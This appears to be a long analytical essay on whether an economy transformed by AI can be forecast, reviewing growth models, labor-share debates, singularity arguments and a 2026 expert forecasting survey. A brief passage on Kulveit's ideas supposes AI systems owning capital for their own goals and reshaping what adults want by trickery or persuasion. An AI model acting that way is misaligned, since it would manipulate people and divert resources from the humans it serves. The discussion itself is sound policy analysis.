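d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, it is constant, as with compound interest. If *b* is 1, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles, rising from 3% to 6% and then to 12%. Solving the equation gives a growth rate after *t* years of *g*/(1 − *bgt*), where *g* is today's rate. This becomes infinite when *t* = 1/(*b* × *g*).

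| *b* | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 333 |

These calculations start from 3% growth. With *b* = 1, growth would accelerate gradually for three decades, and then all the remaining growth would happen in about three years.

It is hard to estimate *b* from past growth. An economy that starts out growing at 3% a year is growing at 3.5% after fifty years if *b* = 0.1, and at 2.6% if *b* = −0.1, even though growth slowly dies away in the second case. Average US growth has varied by about that much from one thirty-year period to the next. Even a good estimate from past data might not hold in the future, because AI matters in these models through its potential to change *b*.

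It could do so by building machines or by making discoveries.

In an economy that doesn't need workers, output depends only on the stock of machines. A technical note by Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the growth rate as *sq* − *δ*, where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *q* is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and *δ* is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose people invest a quarter of output and machines lose 5% of their value a year. If two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year, the economy grows 7.5% a year. If it takes $3.50 of machines to produce that dollar, roughly the ratio Korinek and colleagues use for the United States today, the economy grows 2.1%, an ordinary rate. To grow 30% a year, the economy would need each dollar of machines to produce $1.40 a year.

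Full automation makes explosive growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. A robot that costs less than a year's pay for the worker it replaces would have a *q* above 1 at today's prices, and an economy full of such robots would grow very fast. In the 2026 version of their review, Trammell and Korinek go further than the formula alone supports, finding that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are.

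Full automation is a demanding condition, though. Trammell told Epoch AI that he had traced spending on American semiconductors back through all the suppliers to find the share that went to owners of capital. Under full automation, that share would be 100%. It has stayed at about 50%, although the detailed data come out only every five years and would be slow to show a change.

Discoveries are harder to model because ideas get harder to find. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States has had to grow about three times as fast as the productivity it produces, so doubling the effort yields about a third of a doubling in productivity. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that every gain in productivity gives the world that much more AI research. The first third of a doubling leads to another ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and these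 shrinking gains add up to half a doubling. If each doubling of effort instead yielded 1.2 doublings of productivity, the next round would bring 1.44, the one after that 1.73, and the gains would keep growing. The outcome depends on whether doubling research effort yields more or less than one doubling of productivity. This is why Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation but might not cause one by itself.

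Returns could be much higher in AI research than in the economy at large, and progress in one field can speed up progress in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a January 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, models these effects. Korinek discussed it in a podcast episode, *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026). To use invented numbers, if doubling research effort yields 0.6 of a doubling in software and 0.5 in chips, either feedback loop would die out on its own. But better software and better chips both supply more AI researchers, so together they return 1.1 doublings and growth accelerates. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes the conditions in Davidson and colleagues' paper as demanding.

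The analysis so far treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That seems wrong, so the paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them. On this view, a laboratory could run a million copies of its model and still be held up by one task that none of them can do.

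*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several limits that could stop the growth in practice: computing power, energy, data, hardware, the pace of experiments, human decisions and diminishing returns. It adds that a feedback loop does not imply any particular growth rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also expects shortages of training data and of computing power for experiments to slow progress. Some of these limits would loosen as the economy grew, because a richer economy can pay for more chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this possibility in its models.

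Trammell described two other limits on the speed of technological progress to Epoch AI. The first is that research takes time however many people do it. More engineers can improve an assembly line faster, but even an infinite number could achieve only so much in five minutes. The usual equation has no such limit. The second is that companies invest in a new product because they expect to profit from it before someone copies or beats it. If improvements come too quickly, no company earns enough to pay for the next one, and AI companies already lose their leads within months.

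He thinks these brakes can sometimes count against the skeptics. People coordinate slowly because each of them holds only a small part of a project in mind. If large AI systems can hold all of it, this limit on research would suddenly ease, and a model that left the limit out would predict too little growth.

### Weak links

The third family of models treats work as a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In these models, large gains arrive only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

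Economists usually write this as a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, tasks are like the ingredients of a recipe, and extra flour is useless without eggs. At one, a task that becomes cheaper keeps the same share of spending. Above one, people can largely do without whatever is scarce. In symbols, with *w* for a task's weight in the economy and *x* for how much of it people or machines do:

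*Y* = (Σ *w x*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Suppose humans keep doing tasks with a combined weight of 0.4 and machines do the rest. If the elasticity *σ* is below one, the machine tasks' terms in the sum vanish as those tasks become free and unlimited, and output can rise to at most 0.4^(1/*ρ*) times its starting level. At *σ* = 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the limit is 2.5 times the starting level. At 0.8, *ρ* is −0.25 and the limit is 39 times. At 0.9 it is about 3,800 times, and at one or above there is no limit.

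This assumes that people do the same amount of the human tasks as before. If everyone who lost a job moved into those tasks, people would do 2.5 times as much of them. The limits at 0.5 and 0.8 would then rise to about 6 and 98, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

A finance ministry would therefore want to know whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.8. The next table shows why it can't look this up. The table gives total output, starting from 1, when machines multiply the amount of work done in the automated tasks.

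| Automated tasks multiply by | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.058 | 1.059 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 15 |
| no limit | 2.5 | 39 |

The two economies respond almost identically to changes of the size economists normally study, and diverge only after a change far larger than any in the data.

Existing estimates of the elasticity rest on little evidence. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to one study of three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates fall on both sides of one. The elasticity also probably varies between tasks. For example, washing someone's hair can't replace cutting it, but a podcast is still useful without a transcript. People also find substitutes more easily when they have years to reorganize, so a short-run estimate would probably overstate the bottlenecks.

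The best indirect evidence comes from computing. When the elasticity is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on something as it becomes plentiful. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell gloomily restated Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, as the value of a computation halving every 18 months. As a counterexample, Patel noted that renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs more now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better, because AI has given people more valuable uses for it.

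Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, have gone furthest in fitting a weak-links model to history. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in some of their simulations, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

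Jones still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Growth in the model eventually explodes, and different inputs can make this happen sooner. In the fastest scenario, where every task improves at the pace of Moore's law, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that machines will take over tasks much earlier than Jones will consider.

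That objection is about speed, which probably matters more than the elasticity for the next decade or so. Jones co-wrote both the paper with 4% more output by 2040 and the Anthropic paper with 15.4% growth in 2030. The elasticity is 0.5 in the Anthropic paper and even lower in the other. In the Anthropic paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work within four years, which is enough to produce fast growth without an unusual theory.

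Bottlenecks could persist even after human work ends. GDP growth is an average across goods, weighted by what people spend on each. Trammell suggested to Epoch AI that spending might keep moving toward whatever is new and still difficult to make, while anything machines can produce without limit becomes too cheap to have much weight in the average. Measured growth could then look ordinary for a while even though the economy had changed radically. He doubts this effect would keep measured growth low for long.

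### One model with everything in it

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model combines the three approaches. In its first part, investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", the amount of hardware adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. The second part converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. The third part uses those tasks in a conventional growth model with a constant elasticity, and the extra output pays for more chips.

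With its default settings, GATE projected world growth of 23% in 2027. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both gave that outcome about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Fradkin pointed to housing and clinical trials, which would be hard to speed up in two years. Benzell wondered how people who dig ore by hand in Africa would become so much more productive so soon. A few weeks before 2027, even a strong quarter in the United States has brought growth at an annual rate of only 4.3%.

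GATE's default forecast depends on how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of work. Its designers assumed an amount that would be enough to automate everything, assumed that about 10% of tasks were automated already, and drew an S-shaped curve between the two. The method comes from an earlier model by Davidson. Trammell told Epoch AI that this interpolation "seems totally made up", and the Epoch researcher interviewing him agreed. Empiricrafting also criticizes GATE for giving every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution, so that trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus as well as for any other task, though many respectable macroeconomic models do the same.

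Trammell prefers to extrapolate from data on past automation rather than interpolate toward a guessed endpoint. Once AI has fully automated some kinds of work, economists could measure what share of the remaining work each increase in computing power automates. They can already track the length of the software tasks that AI completes, which the evaluation group METR measures. If AI jumps from automating almost nothing to almost everything, there will be too little data to extrapolate from.

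### Will anyone still earn a wage?

A model could predict growth exactly and still be wrong about who receives the money. Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, disagreed about labor's share of income when Patel interviewed them, though both accepted the premise that machines will eventually make many goods with no human work anywhere in the supply chain.

Imas thinks wages could survive in what he calls the relational sector, where customers value a product partly because a person took part in it. The sector extends beyond performances such as ballet. For example, a doctor might hand over every task to AI except explaining the diagnosis, and patients might pay a good deal for that explanation. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print, and they bid much more when a person had made it than when AI had. When they learned that there were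 500 copies, their bids for the human print fell a lot, while their bids for the AI print stayed the same. Imas takes this to mean that the buyers wanted a connection with the artist, which AI can't supply.

The rest of his argument depends on satiation. If people have as much food, transport and entertainment as they want, those things become so cheap that they take up very little of anyone's budget. The money goes instead to people whose time is still scarce, so labor's share of income stays high.

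Trammell replied by imagining an economist in medieval Mongolia who sees that some services, such as singing, need a person and that others, such as transport by horse, don't. Asked what will happen when machines make everything plentiful, the economist reasons that people will soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could want and will spend the rest of their income on singers. Centuries later, people are vastly richer but spend almost nothing on singers, because they kept inventing other things to buy. Trammell expects this to continue, which would take the labor share toward zero, though he allows that it could go either way.

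The two positions again assume different elasticities, this time for how readily people substitute between human services and machine-made goods. If human services start at 10% of spending and machine-made goods become a hundred times as plentiful, human services end up with 92% of spending at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1% at an elasticity of 2. New kinds of machine-made goods have a similar effect to a higher elasticity, because they give people a reason to keep buying after they have enough of the existing ones.

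Trammell's second argument is about savings. Someone who never tires of what capital can buy will save more than someone who does, and in the long run will own most of the wealth. Other people's preferences will then hardly matter. Imas answered that rich people have mostly wanted admiration, have built things like libraries, and have eventually died. But he had no reply to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth this way.

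### Working backward

Imas puts little weight on any individual economist's forecast, including his own. He proposes starting from an outcome, such as a labor share of zero, and asking what would have to be true for it to happen. Economists can then use the answer to decide which data to collect.

Imas tried this on a popular essay by the firm Citrini, in which AI puts office workers out of their jobs, their spending collapses and the economy shrinks. For output to fall while technology is improving, the owners of capital would have to reach a point where they wanted nothing more, and they would also have to stop investing. It is hard to imagine people who own human-level AI choosing not to build another data center. This reasoning, which doesn't require a forecast, leaves mass unemployment possible but makes a shrinking economy look very unlikely.

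To work backward from the labor share, researchers need to know how much extra customers would pay to keep a person in each part of a service, and how quickly they would give up the human as the price rose. Researchers could ask people to choose between versions of a medical visit or a tutoring session with different parts automated, but hardly anyone has done so. Imas complains that economists also lack basic figures on how demand responds to prices and on which jobs are appearing and disappearing, and he wants a "Manhattan Project for data".

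As the Mongolian example shows, such a project couldn't measure demand for goods that don't exist yet, a limit that Patel pointed out and Imas accepted. Good data on tutoring and medicine would show whether people tire of today's machine-made goods, but not whether they would tire of a drug that AI invents in 2040.

### Unknown numbers and unknown models

Some of this uncertainty is about parameter values. A planner who accepts the weak-links model but doesn't know the elasticity can run the model at 0.5 and 0.8, see which decisions change, and pay for research that might narrow the range. Treasuries routinely do this with interest rates.

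Not knowing which model applies is a worse problem. Ruan observes that growth models differ in their assumptions about how the economy works, as well as in their forecasts. In the model that most AI researchers borrow, a shortage of researchers holds back growth, so automating their work speeds it up. Trammell pointed out that in the simplest versions of a rival model, progress depends only on how much money companies spend on research. Taken literally, those versions imply that replacing every scientist with a machine would have no effect on progress. A planner could not learn from surveys of patients or studies of occupations which model describes an economy run by AI.

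A model's equations can also rule out an outcome regardless of the inputs. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce a singularity because they left out the feedback from research to better AI. If someone ran it a million times with random inputs, the estimated probability of growth accelerating to infinity would be zero. That result would come entirely from the choice of equations, and better data on the inputs would not correct it.

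## Is there a reason of principle why this economy cannot be foreseen?

Better data would settle some of the disagreements between economic models of AI. But several writers have argued that even an economist with perfect knowledge of the present could not foresee an economy run by advanced AI. If they are right, a government that pays for better forecasts of that economy is wasting its money.

### Minds beyond ours

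The best-known argument of this kind comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which starts from the speed at which problems get solved. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can imagine a design and reject it in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. Machines that do this better than people would solve problems faster still, and could then design their own successors. Vinge said he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the result would be as different from the human past as people are from other animals. He wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to have trouble seeing past this change, because their most careful extrapolations now ended at "an opaque wall across the future".

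He also distinguished "weakly" from "strongly" superhuman minds, and only the strong kind would make the economy impossible to foresee. A mind like ours that runs a million times faster is weakly superhuman. Economists can treat it as an enormous supply of labor, which ordinary growth models can accommodate. A strongly superhuman mind would think in ways that no amount of speed could give a person, just as a dog that thought for a thousand years would probably not arrive at human insights.

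Vinge's essay contains some economic forecasts. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and laws against the technology to fail because the advantage of having it would be too great. He inferred what governments and companies would do from the fact that they compete. The economist Robin Hanson thought that this kind of reasoning could predict more than Vinge allowed.

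Hanson gathered responses to Vinge in 1998 and wrote one himself. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't form abstract ideas at all, whereas people can, and what people know about physics, computing and competition applies to minds very unlike theirs. However clever the inhabitants of a future economy are, they will have limited energy and matter and will have to choose how to use them. If many agents compete for those resources, the wasteful ones will tend to lose. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has been.

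In the email debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly knows nothing about human society but still avoids large animals, including people, so it predicts us well enough for its own purposes. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Economists can still say something about how a rise in the price of aluminum affects the price of aircraft.

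Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and he defended a milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He even described a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but could draw on extraordinarily good intuition. For planning, he considered three scenarios, namely no singularity, a fast take-off and a slow take-off. He wrote that speculating about superhuman minds is a matter of life and death if the take-off is slow. Hanson complained that the concept of a singularity had shrunk to little more than a claim that big changes will come when superhuman minds do.

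The philosopher Karl Popper had made a tighter argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), one that doesn't require superhuman minds. History depends partly on what people discover, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The logic is hard to fault, but the argument applies to the content of discoveries and much less to their pace. Moore's law held for decades, although in 1965 Gordon Moore could not have described most of the inventions that kept it going.

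### How far competition gets you

Hanson later tried to show how much a forecaster could say. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he described a world of emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. He assumed that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and that competition among ems is fierce and mostly unregulated. He also assumed that nobody understands the copied brains well enough to change them much, so ems want roughly what people want.

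Hanson then applied textbook economics. An employer can copy a good worker as often as she likes, so wages fall to about the cost of running the hardware. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. The economy doubles roughly every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. Ordinary humans have to retire and live on their investments. He thought the whole era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaced it.

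Ten years later, the first assumption looks wrong. The machines that now do office work learned from text, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book's claims about the friendships, habits and retirement of ems depend on ems having human minds, so we can learn little from them about the AI we have. The reasoning behind its wage forecast has held up better. It assumes only that workers are cheap to copy and that owners compete to rent them out, and it implies that a person can't earn much more than the cost of a machine that does the same work equally well.

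Even that result depends on competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, replying to Vinge in the same 1998 collection, suspected that there might not be many competing agents after a singularity. One company or government might control the most capable systems, and the owner would then set the price of their work. Physics and scarcity would still apply, so a finance ministry could be confident that energy would remain scarce. But they would leave undecided nearly everything the ministry cares about, including who would own the power stations.

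### A wage tax that stops working

Economists have their own version of the claim that old models must be discarded. In the 1960s, many of them forecast the effects of policy from statistical relationships in past data. For example, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so governments seemed able to trade higher inflation for lower unemployment. In the 1970s, people came to expect high inflation and built it into wages and prices, and many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people adapt their behavior to the rules they face, so a relationship measured under one set of rules may not hold under another.

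Suppose a town has 1,000 office workers. Each takes home $40,000 and the government collects another $10,000 in wage tax, so each worker costs the employer $50,000 and the tax raises $10 million. For decades no machine could do the work, and employers kept everyone on whenever the government raised the tax. An economist who studied those years would predict that raising the tax to $12,000 per worker would bring in $12 million.

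Now suppose AI can do a quarter of the jobs for $51,000 each. At the old tax rate, workers are still cheaper. At the new rate, a worker costs $52,000, and employers replace 250 workers with AI. The government collects $12,000 from each of the other 750, or $9 million, less than it collected before the increase.

More data from the earlier decades wouldn't have helped, because employers then had no alternative to hiring people. But the economist could have avoided the mistake by asking what a machine would cost. Lucas similarly wanted economists to build models from what people want and what technology allows, and use them to work out how people would behave under new rules. The Lucas critique is therefore a strong objection to extending old trends, but only a weak one to forecasting in general.

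Lucas was writing about changes in policy, and he could treat tastes and technology as fixed because a central bank doesn't alter either when it raises interest rates. Transformative AI changes technology by definition. To predict wage tax revenue in 2040, an economist would need to know the price of a machine that nobody has built.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an economic forecast can change what it predicts. Social scientists call this reflexivity. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. If all medical students had taken his advice, hospitals would have run short of radiologists and had to pay them more.

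Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this is happening with AGI. AI companies and their investors promise a transformed civilization at some vague future date. Nobody can check the promise now, so it keeps attracting money and political attention for much longer than ordinary product hype would. The money pays for research that could produce the technology, while the sense that it is inevitable discourages regulation. His evidence consists of statements and documents from leaders in the field, which show what they promised but not how much of the investment would have happened anyway.

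If he is even partly right, one of forecasters' better sources is less reliable than it seems. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs that carry real information about the future, because investors are risking their own money. But an investor who buys data centers because of a forecast of AGI by 2030 adds no evidence for that forecast, and a forecaster who then cites the investment is partly citing his own prediction.

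The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, if the forecaster knows how they will react. Suppose unemployment will reach 12% without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough preparation to cut the eventual rate by half a point. A forecast of 12% would then lead to unemployment of 6%, but a forecast of 8% would lead to 12 − (0.5 × 8) = 8% and so be correct.

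This works only if the reaction is smooth. Suppose parliament acts when the official forecast is 10% or more, and that its action brings unemployment down to 6%. If the forecast is below 10%, parliament does nothing and unemployment reaches 12%. Any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong, however good her data. She can still correctly say that unemployment will be 12% without action and 6% with it, which parliament would find more useful than a single number.

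Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if enough people believed it. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy soon will build the chips and power stations that make it possible, while investors who expect a long wait won't, which delays the transformation. Facts about today's technology can't settle which will happen, because the outcome depends on what people come to believe. This looks to me like the closest thing to a real limit in principle on forecasting, but it is an odd objection to planning, because a government can influence which future it gets by building power stations itself or refusing to.

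### The assumptions nobody writes down

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most economic work on life after AGI is irrelevant or misleading because economists keep the basic structure of the economy the same and change only a few numbers. He thinks their mathematics is usually correct, but that they make mistaken assumptions without noticing when they reduce a complicated world to a handful of quantities and equations.

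One such assumption is that only people consume. Companies seek profits, but the profits eventually go to human owners and workers who spend them. If AI systems came to own capital and spend it on their own goals, the economy might grow without benefiting people. Another assumption is that people's wants are fairly stable. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by force or trickery but often by explaining something or letting the child try it. Kulveit suggests that AI systems might be able to do the same to adults, and that the law might have to protect adults as it now protects children.

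Models also assume that property rights will hold. In practice, owning a house or a share usually means having an entry in a database that a state is willing to enforce. Trammell's argument that the most patient savers will end up with most of the wealth depends on courts honoring their claims for many decades, through what might be the largest upheaval in the history of property.

Kulveit's most concrete example concerns comparative advantage, the principle that trade benefits both sides even when one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because she can't practice law while she is typing. Some economists expect people to keep working alongside AI for the same reason. But the example depends on the lawyer's time being scarce, and an AI company that wants more typing can start another copy. A person's work is then worth about what the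 extra copy costs to run, which might be a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that wage, nobody would bother to hire, supervise and insure a person, even though the principle would still hold in theory.

He also calculates that if an analysis relies on ten assumptions that could each reverse its result, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is correct if the assumptions are independent, but the analysis can reach the right answer even when some of them fail. If each failure reverses a yes-or-no answer, two failures cancel out. The answer is then right about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss but far more often than 0.6%.

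Readers who responded to Kulveit mostly agreed with him. One was an economist who has built a growth model around hardware and software instead of capital and labor. He blamed academic publishing, where reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and small changes to standard models are much easier to publish. Another thought Kulveit had missed market power, since most models assume strong competition and AI might concentrate market power, especially in hardware. A third proposed treating an AI system as a firm and studying it with the tools economists use for contractors who know more than their clients.

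A sympathetic reader raised the most useful objection. He asked for examples, because he couldn't see how AI consumers or altered preferences would undermine some models' predictions of explosive growth or a falling labor share. Kulveit replied that the hidden assumptions were unlikely to hold. He put the chance that they would at about one in a thousand for Acemoglu's paper and one in a hundred for an essay by Trammell, and named Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake. But the probabilities are his own judgments, and they don't answer the reader's question, because output can grow at 30% a year whoever consumes it.

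I think the objection holds for forecasts of growth but not for policy. If AI systems did much of the consuming, a government that aimed for higher GDP could achieve it while its citizens got poorer. If AI could reshape what people want, a government could no longer judge a policy just by asking them whether they liked the result.

None of this makes the economy unforeseeable in principle. Kulveit himself recommends either widening the analysis to include politics, law and military power, or narrowing it to a small question and stating clearly where the answer applies.

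### From "we cannot forecast" to "we should not plan"

Even if the pessimists about forecasting are right, concluding that governments shouldn't prepare requires a further step. The economist Tyler Cowen took a similar step in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He was writing about whether AI might destroy humanity and whether to slow it down, but the reasoning also applies to taxes and pensions.

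Cowen wrote that most Americans alive today have never lived through radical technological change. He argued that nobody can foresee the long-term or even medium-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also thought that people grow gloomier the longer they think about an unknown future, because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how a complicated society holds together. He concluded that we should "take the plunge", since the calm period is ending whatever we do.

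The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what was going to happen would not reassure anyone.

Alexander tried several ways to rescue Cowen's argument and rejected them all. One was that disasters of this size are so rare that we need strong evidence before we worry, but the rate depends on what we count. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. Another was that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance, but anyone can lower that number by listing more possibilities. He also rejected treating a danger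 as zero until somebody proves it, which he says is how doctors reasoned when they had no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which gives a 50% chance to any statement you know nothing about, can also produce inconsistent probabilities. It would give 50% to each of three statements: that growth in 2040 will exceed 10%, that it will exceed 20%, and that it will fall between 10% and 20%. But if the last two each have a 50% chance, the first must be certain. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't determine the probabilities someone would need to plan a budget.

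Cowen was also less agnostic than he claimed. He expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he ruled out international cooperation. He supported AI safety work and had helped fund some of it, so he did not think that people who can't predict the future should do nothing about it.

His case holds up best against detailed plans. A plan that depends on five independent guesses, each with a 70% chance of being right, has about a 17% chance of working. His point about gloom also applies. Anyone can picture a million office workers losing their jobs, but in 1920 hardly anyone could have said which restaurants and offices would employ the young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators.

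But Cowen's argument doesn't support leaving policy as it is. A government that sells thirty-year bonds and promises pensions on the assumption of 2% growth has already made a forecast, and that forecast is uncertain too. He says himself that standing still isn't an option, which also applies to a finance minister who hopes it is safe to wait.

Alexander's reply shows that ignorance is no reason to relax, but it gives no way to choose precautions, and a precaution can do harm. Sarma and colleagues suggest following defense planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That seems right up to a point, but those planners know roughly what an invasion looks like. A finance ministry preparing for transformative AI doesn't yet know whether it will have too little tax revenue or more than it can sensibly spend.

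## What do economists, AI specialists and markets expect now?

A finance ministry that can't foresee an economy run by AI can still find out what informed people expect. The most thorough attempt to ask them is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026 by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and 13 colleagues, including Tetlock and Trammell.

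### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at think tanks. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

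Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the study. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and just two came from a list of well-known economists that included the Nobel winners. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to North Americans and to people with long careers. The correction lowered one of the study's headline numbers, economists' forecast of labor-force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

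Participants read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but slowly. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any five-day programming job, and taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs companies as well as a very good chief executive. Robots fix the plumbing and do all the work in advanced factories. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

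Each participant then estimated the chance that a panel of experts in 2030 would pick each scenario as the closest match. Economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, with 45% on slow and 13% on rapid. The public put 18% on rapid. Anyone who expected even less progress than in the slow scenario still had to choose it.

By December 2026, four years before the deadline, parts of the slow scenario are already out of date. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots are much further behind. In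 *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Ordinary office work falls in between. In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

A single label describes this unevenness poorly. In December 2026, an economist who thinks cheap robots matter most for growth and one who thinks automated science matters most could see the same evidence and disagree about which scenario the world is heading for.

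### The forecasts

The table gives each group's median answers. Growth figures are annual averages for 2045 to 2049, and each range runs from the median 10th-percentile answer to the median 90th-percentile answer.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, with no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth after rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
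| Range for growth after rapid progress | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Participation in 2050, no scenario | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, no scenario | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, rapid progress | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

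Even in the rapid-progress scenario, most of the median forecasts have precedents in US history. Economic growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last owned 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

The ranges are more alarming than the medians. Under rapid progress, economists' range for labor force participation in 2050 is 45.5% to 61%, with a median of 55%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. An official who planned only for the median would ignore outcomes that the same economists consider quite possible.

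The study estimates that AI would shrink the workforce by about 10 million people by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Labor force participation would fall 7 percentage points from its February 2026 level of 62%, but it would fall 2.8 points even with slow AI progress, mostly because the population is aging. The remaining 4.2 points equal about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which the researchers round down to 10 million.

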